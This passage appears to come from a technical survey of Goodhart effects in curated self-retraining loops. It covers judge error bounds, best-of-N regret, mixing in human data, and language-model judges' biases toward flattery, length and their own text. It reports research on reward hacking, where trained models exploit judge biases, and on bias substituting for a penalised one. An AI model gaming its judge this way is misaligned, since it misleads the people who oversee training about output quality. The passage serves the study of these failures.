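Only one output in 100,000 has changed, so human value hardly moves unless those outputs are extremely good or bad. The construction doesn't work with a light tail, such as $e^{-s}$, because the logarithm then grows in proportion to $s$, which cancels the effect of changing fewer outputs. In the heavy-tailed case, the chi-squared divergence is very large, at about 100 million.

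The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary RLHF would increase the score and the divergence together. A curated loop that keeps the best of four has already diverged from the first model by about 0.64 nats after one round, far more than in the construction. The theorem still matters to anyone who monitors a loop by its KL divergence, because a small value doesn't show that the judge's gain is real.

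Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models available in 2024. On text written by a Llama chat model, the scores from one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores, on inputs the Llama model would almost never produce. Producing the best of these inputs 1% of the time would require 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, and if those errors were also independent of human value, the theory would predict no decline. Gao and colleagues measured a decline, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on human value.

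### Errors that depend on human value

When error and value are related, light-tailed error guarantees much less. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which human value is normal with variance 1. The judge scores an output correctly if its value is outside the range −1 to 1, and makes normal errors with variance 4 if it is inside. The judge is unbiased at every level of value, and all its errors are light-tailed. But the highest scores go to outputs inside the range, because the errors there vary more than human value does. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average human value as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the highest-scoring outputs cluster at the upper end of the range. In both cases, average human value stops rising while the judge score can rise without limit.

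El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a judge whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of human value, but have heavier tails for worse outputs. As selection by this judge becomes stronger, the average human value of the selected outputs falls without bound. A developer who checked the judge's bias and error variance separately for good and bad outputs would find nothing wrong.

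Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where we can calculate how fast human value falls. Human value $g$ is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and minimum 0. The judge's errors are at least 1, and the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-g(x^k-1)}$ for an output of value $g$, so large errors are most likely on the worst outputs. Multiplying this chance by the starting density $e^{-g}$ shows that, among outputs with errors above $m$, human value is exponentially distributed with mean $1/m^k$. For $k = 3$ and $m = 10$, that mean is 0.001, down from 1. Over all outputs, the errors follow a power law. A larger $k$ makes its tail lighter but makes human value fall faster, so a lighter tail can be worse when error and value are related.

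Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as selection becomes ever stronger.

| Outcome | Correlation among selected outputs | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

Independent normal errors are benign under threshold selection. They also leave the correlation unchanged in the loop with unlimited candidates, because each round only shifts the averages. The four-kinds judge is a strong case when it scores judge-pleasing answers 2.5 and a weak case, with a final human value of 1.73, when it scores them 2.0.

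The terms "weak" and "strong" have changed meaning between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when the correlation goes to zero and strong when it turns negative. The effect under independent power-law errors and a bounded human value therefore counts as strong in 2024 and as weak in 2025.

### Regret bounds for best-of-N

Another approach compares a method with the best any method could do using the same judge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider methods that can sample from a model, see how probable each sample was, and get scores from an imperfect judge. They measure the judge's inaccuracy by $\varepsilon^2$, its average squared error over the model's outputs. Regret is how far a method falls short, in human value, of a chosen target, which can be any distribution of outputs.

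The result depends on the target's coverage $C$, which is one plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the first model. If the target is the first model restricted to some set of outputs, $C$ is one divided by that set's probability under the first model. In the example, $C$ is 10 for excellent answers.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in every case, for any $C$ of at least 16 that the model allows. Good answers that the first model rarely gives are therefore hard to reach safely, even with unlimited computing power, because the judge's average error over common answers is a poor guide to its error on rare ones.

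For best-of-$N$, they show that regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R$ is the top of the scale on which both judge and humans score. The first term reflects the chance that $N$ samples include nothing as good as the target, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the cost of judge error. Selecting the best of $N$ makes no output more than $N$ times as common, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns that into a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. In a loop that keeps the best of four, $N$ is $4^t$, so each round cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second.

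With the best choice of $N$, regret shrinks as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues show that for every $N$ there is a case where best-of-$N$ has regret of about that size, even though coverage is good and a better method could get down to about $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two regrets are 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-$N$ matches the better rate if no output is much more common under the target than under the first model.

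Their alternative is pessimistic, in the sense that it trusts high scores less when they belong to rare outputs. It samples from

$$p(x) = p_0(x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r_J(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This distribution maximises the average judge score minus $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence. The weight of an output rises in proportion to its score above $\lambda$, where the curated loop would raise it exponentially. With the right $\beta$, regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

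The four-kinds judge has $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01 \times 3.5^2$, or 0.1225. The recommended setting for the pessimistic method, $\beta = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$, is 0.11. This gives 87% excellent answers and 13% judge-pleasing ones, with an average human value of 1.60. Best-of-$N$ reaches at most 1.41, at $N = 13$, and the loop with unlimited candidates peaks at 1.19. However, a developer would have to know $\varepsilon$ and $C$ to choose this $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.005 or less, the pessimistic method also gives only judge-pleasing answers.

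In experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method rose and then stayed roughly level. Huang and colleagues also point out that exponential reweighting, $p_0(x)\,e^{r_J(x)/\beta}$, can miss the optimal guarantee for every choice of $\beta$. Since a curated loop with unlimited candidates produces this distribution with $\beta = 1/t$ after $t$ rounds, there may be no stopping point that achieves the optimal guarantee.

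The pessimistic method helps only if the penalty is measured from the original model. Suppose a developer applies the method repeatedly to the four-kinds example, measuring the penalty from the newest model each round and keeping $\beta$ at 0.11. Human value is 1.60 after the first round, 0.05 after the second and −1 after the third.

### What carries over to repeated rounds

Ferbach and colleagues proved their convergence theorem for repeated rounds, and Yi and colleagues did the same for the verifier with a centre. The theorems of Laidlaw, Kwa, Huang, Majka, El-Mhamdi and their co-authors concern a single optimisation from a fixed starting point, so whether each applies to repeated rounds depends on its assumptions.

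The correlation bound applies to every generation of any loop, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model was produced, only on the model never producing an output that was impossible for the first one. The best-of-$N$ results apply to loops that always keep the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, since $t$ such rounds are equivalent to selecting once from $K^t$ candidates. Threshold results describe these loops approximately, with a threshold near the top $1/K^t$ of scores. Results for KL-penalised training apply to loops with unlimited candidates. When a judge picks by the softer rule among a few candidates, only the general inequalities apply.

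All of this assumes that retraining reproduces the judge's picks exactly. A real model generalises from them and may begin to produce outputs that were extremely rare before. The ratio $p_t/p_0$ can then exceed $K^t$, and the limit on average error fails. The correlation bound still holds, but using it requires measuring $\chi^2$, and a few very unusual outputs can account for nearly all of $\chi^2$. In the power-law construction above, one output in 100,000 contributes the entire 100 million. A sample of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly miss it and give an estimate near zero.

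### Whether a safe stopping point can be known

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what people want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, they say, a developer can't tell harmless ones from those that lead to collapse. They conclude that there must be a fixed limit, set on principle, on how far general-purpose AI is optimised.

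The four-kinds example supports part of this argument. The judges that score the fourth kind 1.9 and 2.5 have similar correlations with human value, yet human value keeps rising under one and peaks in the second round under the other. But a developer doesn't need to find the peak to stop safely. With correct figures for $\rho$, $\sigma_H$ and $\chi^2$, the correlation bound shows that the model is better after each of the first three rounds than it was before training. The argument is strongest where errors are too rare to estimate those figures from a labelled sample.

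*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that pursues a fixed objective which only approximates what its designer wants. The paper calls the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best an agent could do with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes. The lower one is what a capable agent achieves by maximising an objective unrelated to those wishes. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also yields valuable results.

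The number of rounds in a curated loop acts as a similar limit, though the danger is smaller in one respect. Marklund and colleagues' agent can bring about outcomes that no uninformed policy would reach, whereas a curated loop with perfect learning only changes how often the first model's outputs appear. Average human value in such a loop therefore can't fall below that of the first model's worst possible output.

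## Mixing human data into every round

Adding the same reference data to every round's training set limits how far the loop can drift, however many rounds it runs. The reference data may come from humans or from the first model.

Ferbach and colleagues give the reference data a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the judge's picks the remaining $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Call this second weight the curated share, $w$. With perfect learning, the next generation is

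$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + w\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

where $H$ is the same growth factor as before. If $\lambda = 1$, half the training data is curated, and if $\lambda = 0.2$, a sixth is.

Every output keeps at least $1-w$ of its reference probability, because the second term is never negative. So a group of outputs with reference share $q$ can never exceed $(1-w)q + w$. Suppose a fifth of the data in the four-kinds example is curated and the first model supplies the rest. Wrong answers that the judge favors then stay below 21% of the output, however high their scores, and average human value stays above 0.8 × 0.79 − 0.2, or 0.43. But poor answers also remain at least 23% of the output, so even a perfect judge can't make the model produce only the best available output.

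Real data limits drift more when no judge selects the model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.2) that a model retrained on real data and its own unselected outputs returns to its best fit to the real data, if it starts close enough to that fit and can represent the data well enough. With a judge, the real distribution is no longer a fixed point of retraining unless all its outputs have the same score.

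### A cap on how much an output can grow

A stronger limit applies when the curated share is small. Suppose that the loop starts from the reference distribution and that, in some generation, no output is more than $M$ times as likely as in the reference. Since $H$ never exceeds $K$, the number of candidates, no output in the next generation can be more than $(1-w) + wKM$ times as likely. This is no larger than $M$ if

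$$M = \frac{1-w}{1-Kw} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

so the cap then holds in every later generation too. It requires $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, which means a curated share below $1/K$.

With four candidates and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cap is 2.5 times, so a flaw in 1% of the reference data can reach at most 2.5% of the output. In the four-kinds example, it settles at about 1.4%.

Ferbach and colleagues use this cap to prove their Theorem 2.4, which says that the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $\log M$. The theorem is much weaker than what the proof establishes. Here $\log M$ is 0.92 nats, and with a divergence that large, a flaw in 1% of outputs could grow to about 34%. This is because KL divergence is an average, so a rare output can become much more common before the average becomes large.

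The cap also makes the judge's average error useful again. The average judge score never falls below its reference value, so human value can fall only if the average error rises. The cap limits that loss to $M-1$ times the average size of the error on the reference data. In the four-kinds example, this is 1.5 × 0.035, or about 0.05 points, however many rounds follow. A labelled sample can still miss rare errors.

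The condition is strict in practice. The curated share must be below 50% when the judge chooses between two candidates, below 25% with four and below 5% with twenty. At or above these shares, the loop may still be safe, but the cap gives no information and the only general limit left is the weaker $(1-w)q + w$.

### Where the mixed loop settles

With very many candidates, we can calculate the end point directly. The growth factor becomes $e^{r_J(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r_J}$ over the current model. At a fixed point, $p_{t+1}$ and $p_t$ are the same distribution $p$, so

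$$p(x) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + w\,p(x)\,\frac{e^{r_J(x)}}{Z}$$

and solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{(1-w)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1 - w\,e^{r_J(x)}/Z}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhao and colleagues derive this formula and prove that the loop converges to it if the reference gives the top set nonzero probability and the starting model gives each output at most a fixed multiple of the reference's probability.

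Expanding the fraction as a geometric series shows where the outputs come from:

$$p(x) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\left[1 + \frac{w\,e^{r_J(x)}}{Z} + \left(\frac{w\,e^{r_J(x)}}{Z}\right)^2 + \dots\right]$$

The first term is fresh reference data, the second is data after one round of selection, and so on. A higher curated share puts more weight on the later terms, where judge error has built up over more rounds.

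The table gives the end points for the four-kinds example, with the first model as the reference. The last column repeats the calculation for the judge that scores the fourth kind 1.9 instead of 2.5.

| Curated share | Judge-pleasing but wrong | Average judge score | Average human value | Human value if the fourth kind scores 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
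| 20% | 3.1% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 9.2% | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 33.4% | 1.47 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 73.2% | 2.09 | −0.48 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.50 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

For the judge that scores the fourth kind 2.5, the best curated share is about 19%. Above about 28%, the loop ends with a worse model than it started with. At 20%, excellent answers become 1.5 times as common as in the reference, and judge-pleasing answers become 3.1 times as common. At 50%, the factors are 1.2 and 33, so the extra curation makes only the judge-pleasing answers more common. For the other judge, more curation is always better. A developer who can't tell these two judges apart therefore can't tell which share is best.

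Giving the judge fewer candidates helps a lot. When half the data is curated and the judge chooses between pairs, judge-pleasing answers settle at 2.5% instead of 33%, and human value settles at 0.92. Raising the curated share to 60% increases human value slightly, to 0.94.

A short trial can still mislead. With half the data curated and unlimited candidates, human value rises to 0.97 in the second round, falls back to 0.79 by the fifth, and then keeps falling to 0.30. Reference data makes the decline slower and smaller, but human value peaks in the same round as it does without reference data.

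### The judge's score still rises

Theorem 2.3 of Ferbach and colleagues guarantees that selection still has an effect when the loop includes reference data. If the loop starts from the reference distribution, then in every later generation

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r_J}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r_J}\right] + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r_J}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

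The guarantee is loose. With half the data curated and unlimited candidates, the average of $e^{r_J}$ in the four-kinds example rises from 2.78 and settles at 6.18, but the guaranteed minimum is only 2.82. The factor $\lambda/(1+\lambda)^3$ is largest at $\lambda = 1/2$, but that doesn't make $1/2$ the best setting. Zhao and colleagues prove a sharper bound for unlimited candidates, and its long-run value keeps growing with the curated share. Both bounds apply to the judge's score, so they imply better outputs for people only where the judge is right.

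Ferbach and colleagues tested mixing on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 1/2$, so two thirds of each round's training data was real. They used the same judge as in the confidence run. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average score rose and then levelled off. The Fréchet inception distance changed much less than in the earlier run, and precision still increased.

Some of this stability follows from the recipe. Each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the real data, so if the model learned its training data perfectly, no class could fall below two thirds of that share, or 6.7% of the output. Theorem 2.4 probably doesn't explain the rest. Selection kept one image in twenty, which suggests twenty candidates per choice, and the theorem would then apply only if $\lambda$ were below 1/19.

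*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* calls mixing a partial remedy that does not fully restore diversity. This is consistent with the fixed-point formula, in which the end point differs from the reference whenever scores differ. The amount of diversity lost depends on the curated share and the spread of the scores.

### Reference data and unfaithful picks

Real data might also protect a loop in which some users pick by the wrong standard. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* examines this case in its Lemma 3.4. As before, a fraction $\phi$ of the picks follows a different score $\tilde r$, and the rest follow human value. The lemma says that

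$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r_H}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r_H}\right] + \phi(1+\lambda)\left(1-\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^t\right)C$$

where $C$ is the smallest covariance between $e^{r_H}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ in any generation so far. The paper concludes that the model still improves on the real data if $C$ is positive, and that adding real data is not a sufficient defence if $C$ is negative.

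The size of the bound is unreliable. Adding a constant to every $\tilde r$ changes $C$ without changing any picks. When $C$ is positive, the bound can also exceed the actual gain. Suppose half the reference outputs score 0 and half score 1 on both scales, with $\phi = 1/2$, $\lambda = 1$ and unlimited candidates. By the lemma, the eventual gain should be at least 0.65, but it is actually 0.30. The paper's conclusion about a positive $C$ still holds with unlimited candidates, because both kinds of pick then raise the average.

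A negative $C$ only removes the guarantee. The lemma leaves out the contribution of the faithful picks, which may outweigh the damage. If a tenth of the picks in the same half-and-half case follow exactly reversed scores, $C$ is negative, but the share of better outputs still rises from 50% to 64%.

The paper's experiments give more direct evidence of harm. Simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 image classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. An attacker flipped 20% of the preference labels, chosen so that a reward model trained on the altered labels would disagree with the users as much as possible. Without real data, the loop came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Adding real images in various proportions moved the mix of classes back toward that of the real data, but not toward the users' favourites. The paper concludes that a limited amount of real data fails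 to defend against the attack.

Whether that counts as failure depends on what the output is compared with. The users' scores run from 10 for an airplane down to 1 for the last class, so an even mix averages 5.5. The attack alone lowered the output's average score below 5.5, and adding real data raised it again, which reduced drift from a model of the real images. Drift from the best available output remained large, because the real images score 4.5 points below that output on average.

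### Small errors and disagreement among curators

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues analyzed how much the end point changes when the judge's scores change slightly. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to the same set of outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in scores can move the end point by the full distance of 1, provided that some outputs score just below the top. This happens in the four-kinds example when the fourth score rises from 1.9 to 2.1. With reference data and a curated share below $1/K$, changing every score by at most $\eta$ moves any generation by at most

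$$\frac{\eta\,Kw}{4(1-Kw)}$$

With four candidates and a curated share of one sixth, this is $\eta/2$, so raising the fourth score by 0.2 can shift at most a tenth of the probability.

Zhao and colleagues say that a loop achieves "superalignment" if it always improves on the starting model and small score changes have small effects. This definition barely constrains the effects of large errors. The four-kinds judge overrates its favourite answers by 3.5 points, which gives a bound of 1.75. That bound is uninformative because the distance it limits can't exceed 1. The cap on growth still applies, because it doesn't depend on the scores.

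The same condition on the curated share guarantees that the loop converges. Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most $Kw$, and the fixed point is the same for every starting model. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the end point remains unique even when users' tastes shift with what they see. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges for larger curated shares and a finite number of candidates. Their condition becomes stricter as $K$ grows, yet with unlimited candidates the loop can converge for any positive share of reference data. The finite-$K$ condition may therefore be stricter than necessary.

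Their model also allows curators to disagree. With unlimited candidates, the loop follows the average of the exponentiated scores rather than the average score. If half the curators score an output 2 and half score it 0, its average score is 1, but the loop treats it like an output that everyone scores 1.43. Divisive outputs therefore have an advantage over outputs that everyone likes moderately. Reference data limits that advantage in the same way it limits judge error.

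### Compared with a KL penalty

Ferbach et al. and Zhao et al. compare mixing in human data with the KL penalty in RLHF, because both keep the model near a fixed starting point. But the penalty can nearly eliminate low-scoring outputs, while mixing preserves most of them.

This gives the penalty an advantage in the four-kinds example. Suppose the developer will let judge-pleasing answers grow to 3.1%. A KL penalty that produces that share gives 22% excellent answers and a human value of 1.01, compared with 15% and 0.84 for mixing with unlimited candidates. The best setting of the penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, reaches a human value of 1.19.

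The advantage shifts to mixing when the judge's errors are extreme. If the judge scored the fourth kind 25 instead of 2.5, RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ would produce almost only wrong answers. Mixing with a curated share of 20% would limit wrong answers to 21% and keep human value at 0.43. Mixing also protects against heavy-tailed scores, while a KL penalty may not protect against them.

In practice, mixing needs only a stock of reference samples, whereas a KL penalty requires the developer to calculate how probable each output was under the first model and to train on the judge's scores.

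### What the reference data contains

Human-made reference data may lack a flaw that the first model has. Suppose it contains ordinary answers in place of the judge-pleasing ones. With unlimited candidates and a curated share of 20%, the judge-pleasing answers die out and human value settles at 0.91. With a share of 50%, they still grow to 32%, almost as many as when the reference contained them. Above a share of about 26%, selection multiplies them faster than the fresh data dilutes them. With a finite number of candidates $K$, a curated share below $1/K$ always removes a flaw that the reference lacks.

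Data collected from the web may contain model output that isn't labelled as such. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large web-crawled image dataset used for training, already includes generated images. The effect of training on model output depends on whether someone selected it first.

Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the supposed reference data is in fact unselected output from the current model. Substituting this into the update and solving for the fixed point gives the same formula as before, with the curated share replaced by

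$$w' = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-c)}$$

Unselected output slows the loop, but only the ratio of curated to human data determines the end point. If 20% of the data is curated, and half the reference data is the model's own output, the effective curated share is one third, not the 20% the developer believes. Human value in the four-kinds example then settles at 0.69 instead of 0.84, again with the first model's distribution standing in for the human data.

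Selected output, such as the Midjourney images that users chose to enlarge, does more damage. If the same judge had picked the hidden half of the reference data, the effective curated share would be 60%, and human value would settle at 0.04.

An archive of outputs from all earlier generations can prevent further drift, but it doesn't undo the drift already in it. In Lemma A.6, Ferbach and colleagues consider a loop without a judge that retrains on such an archive, mixing the generations in fixed proportions. The model stops changing after the first such round. To move it back toward the human distribution, the developer has to increase the share of human data relative to the archive.

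A model may also train on output from other models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) tests this with a network of image models. In each round, every model trains on 10,000 images, some real and some generated by other models in the network. In one comparison, when real data was present, quality degraded less if outputs passed through fewer models before returning to the model that produced them.

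## Which errors of language-model judges have been seen to grow

How much protection a training loop needs depends on the errors its judge makes. Many developers now use a language model as the judge and prompt it to score an answer or to choose the better of two. Such judges tend to prefer long answers, lists, a confident tone, flattery, text that resembles their own, and whichever answer comes first. Most measurements of these preferences come from single comparisons, with no training on the results. Fewer studies train a model on a judge's choices, and only some of those continue for several rounds.

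### Bias and noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a language-model judge's score into three parts:

$$r_J(x) = r_H(x) + B(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $B(x)$ is the bias (the points the judge gives for features such as length or flattery) and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The paper defines reward hacking as growth of the average bias during training. In a curated loop with unlimited candidates, the average bias grows whenever $B$ has a positive covariance with the exponentiated score.

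Noise has a different effect if the judge would score the same answer differently on another reading. When the noise has the same distribution for every answer, it multiplies all growth factors by the same amount and cancels out. With few candidates, it slows selection but leaves the end point unchanged. Noise no longer cancels out if the judge scores some answers less consistently than others. With unlimited candidates, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ has the same effect as adding $s^2/2$ points to an answer's score. An answer with a standard deviation of 1 therefore gains 0.375 points on one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Divisive outputs gain in the same way when curators disagree.

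A judge's preference for a position in the list is mostly harmless noise. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes judges that tend to pick the first option. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to whichever of two answers comes first, and the pipeline orders them at random. Two equally good answers still win half the time each, but an answer that scores one point higher wins 61% of the time instead of 73%. Selection is about 2.4 times slower when scores are close, but the same outputs win in the end.

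This only works if the order is random. A pipeline that always lists the current answer before its revision would turn a judge's preference for the answer listed first into a preference for older answers, and selection could amplify that bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice with the order swapped. If the verdict flips, the pair counts as a tie or goes to a human.

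### Length, lists and flattery

The other preferences concern the answer itself, so selection can act on them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five of them in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the judges' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature. The judges were three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models.

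The language models preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. Across all five features, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The language models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may differ.

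A strong preference isn't necessarily a large error. Structure had the highest of these preference rates, but the reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked lists too. For vagueness and jargon, they differed more than half the time. The language models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

Some of these preferences probably began as mild ones among human raters. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

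Under the choice rule used so far, an 80% preference corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 points, and a 60% preference to 0.4 points. If people are indifferent to flattery, all 1.4 points are judge error. With unlimited candidates, that error would quadruple the odds of flattering answers in each round, raising their share of the output from 10% to 64% in two rounds.

That calculation assumes the judge would choose the flattering answer 80% of the time on every question. A judge that always chose it on 80% of questions, and never on the rest, would produce the same figure. With that judge, a loop with perfect learning would end up flattering users on 80% of questions. A real model would probably come to flatter users on the other 20% too.

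Whether the spread of flattery makes answers worse depends on which answers flatter. In the four-kinds example without the judge-pleasing answers, a judge might score as people would but add 1.4 points for flattery. If a tenth of the ordinary answers flatter and none of the excellent ones do, flattering ordinary answers score 2.4 and displace excellent answers, which score 2. The loop then ends with answers that people value at 1. But if even one excellent answer in a hundred flatters, it scores 3.4, and the loop ends with excellent answers that flatter, which people value at 2 if they don't mind the flattery.

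Rewarding agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong, because an answer that agrees with them is then also wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so their figures don't measure how much a judge rewards agreement with factual mistakes.

### Text like the judge's own

Estimates of self-preference vary widely. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge chose text from its own model family with how often other judges chose the same text. The excess was 3.80% for a Gemma judge and 2.63% for a Llama judge, which the paper calls rather small. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to show less self-preference. Rewriting all answers in one style also reduced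 it.

In a curated loop, the candidates in each round usually come from one model, so a judge that favors that model's family raises all their scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. Selection can amplify self-preference only if some candidates resemble the judge's own text more than others.

A model can also acquire this resemblance before the loop begins, if developers trained it on text that the judge or a related model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study the resulting bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged head-to-head comparisons between the trained models.

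The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if each judge gives its own student 64% of the wins and the other judge's student 36%, the score is 28%. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair came close to this, with scores of 23.6% and 27.9% for the two student models. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored only −0.1% and 1.7%.

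GPT-4o and Llama may simply favour similar answers. The score compares judges with one another, so it would miss any bias they share. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 against human verdicts, on pairs that included an answer from a related model such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher in the related model's favour than against it. Instructing GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help, but calibrating its verdicts on held-out examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

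Style and formatting explain much of the leakage. The leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was neutralised instead. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths questions.

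### What one round of training adds

Most of these students copied a large model's text. Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In this test, the large model only chose between two answers per prompt. One round of choosing passed on far less of the judge's preferences than one round of copying, with a leakage score of 5.2% compared with 23.6%.

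Leakage neither grew nor disappeared when Li and colleagues trained a new model on answers from one of the students. The score was 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones. No judge selected the answers, so the result shows only that the features judges favor persist after retraining.

A check on the training data can also miss a preference that shows only once training has changed the model's answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examined the reward that DPO implies, which depends on how much more probable training has made an answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers like those in the training data. On the trained model's own answers, which were unlike that data, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance.

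Correcting one preference may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in the answer. They used four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

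Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to a correlated feature. In the loop, the penalty changes the judge's scores and therefore which answers enter the top set. Hedges also take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief may drop them first, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Either way, people who wanted concise and accurate answers got less accurate ones. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on removing such preferences and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

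The correction can also go too far. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples that penalised each feature, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute the increases to penalising preferences that had been no stronger than people's own.

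### Several rounds without a judge

Bias can grow over repeated rounds of training even when nobody selects the outputs, so a study of a judge's influence needs a comparison without a judge. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides one. In most of its experiments, the current model gives one answer to each prompt, and the next model trains on all the answers. The mix of prompts changes between rounds, on the assumption that users will leave if a model serves them badly, so fewer of their prompts reach the next round. The researchers imposed this shift on a fixed schedule instead of observing real users.

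The experiments used six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks. In the first, the model continues extracts from news articles, and preference bias is the share of continuations that a classifier labels right-leaning. The test set has equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, so an unbiased model would score about 50%. The share of left-leaning prompts falls from 40% to 22% over three generations. The second task measures a model's preference for non-creative over creative qualities in text. The third uses maths problems, and disparate bias is the difference in accuracy between easy school problems and hard olympiad ones.

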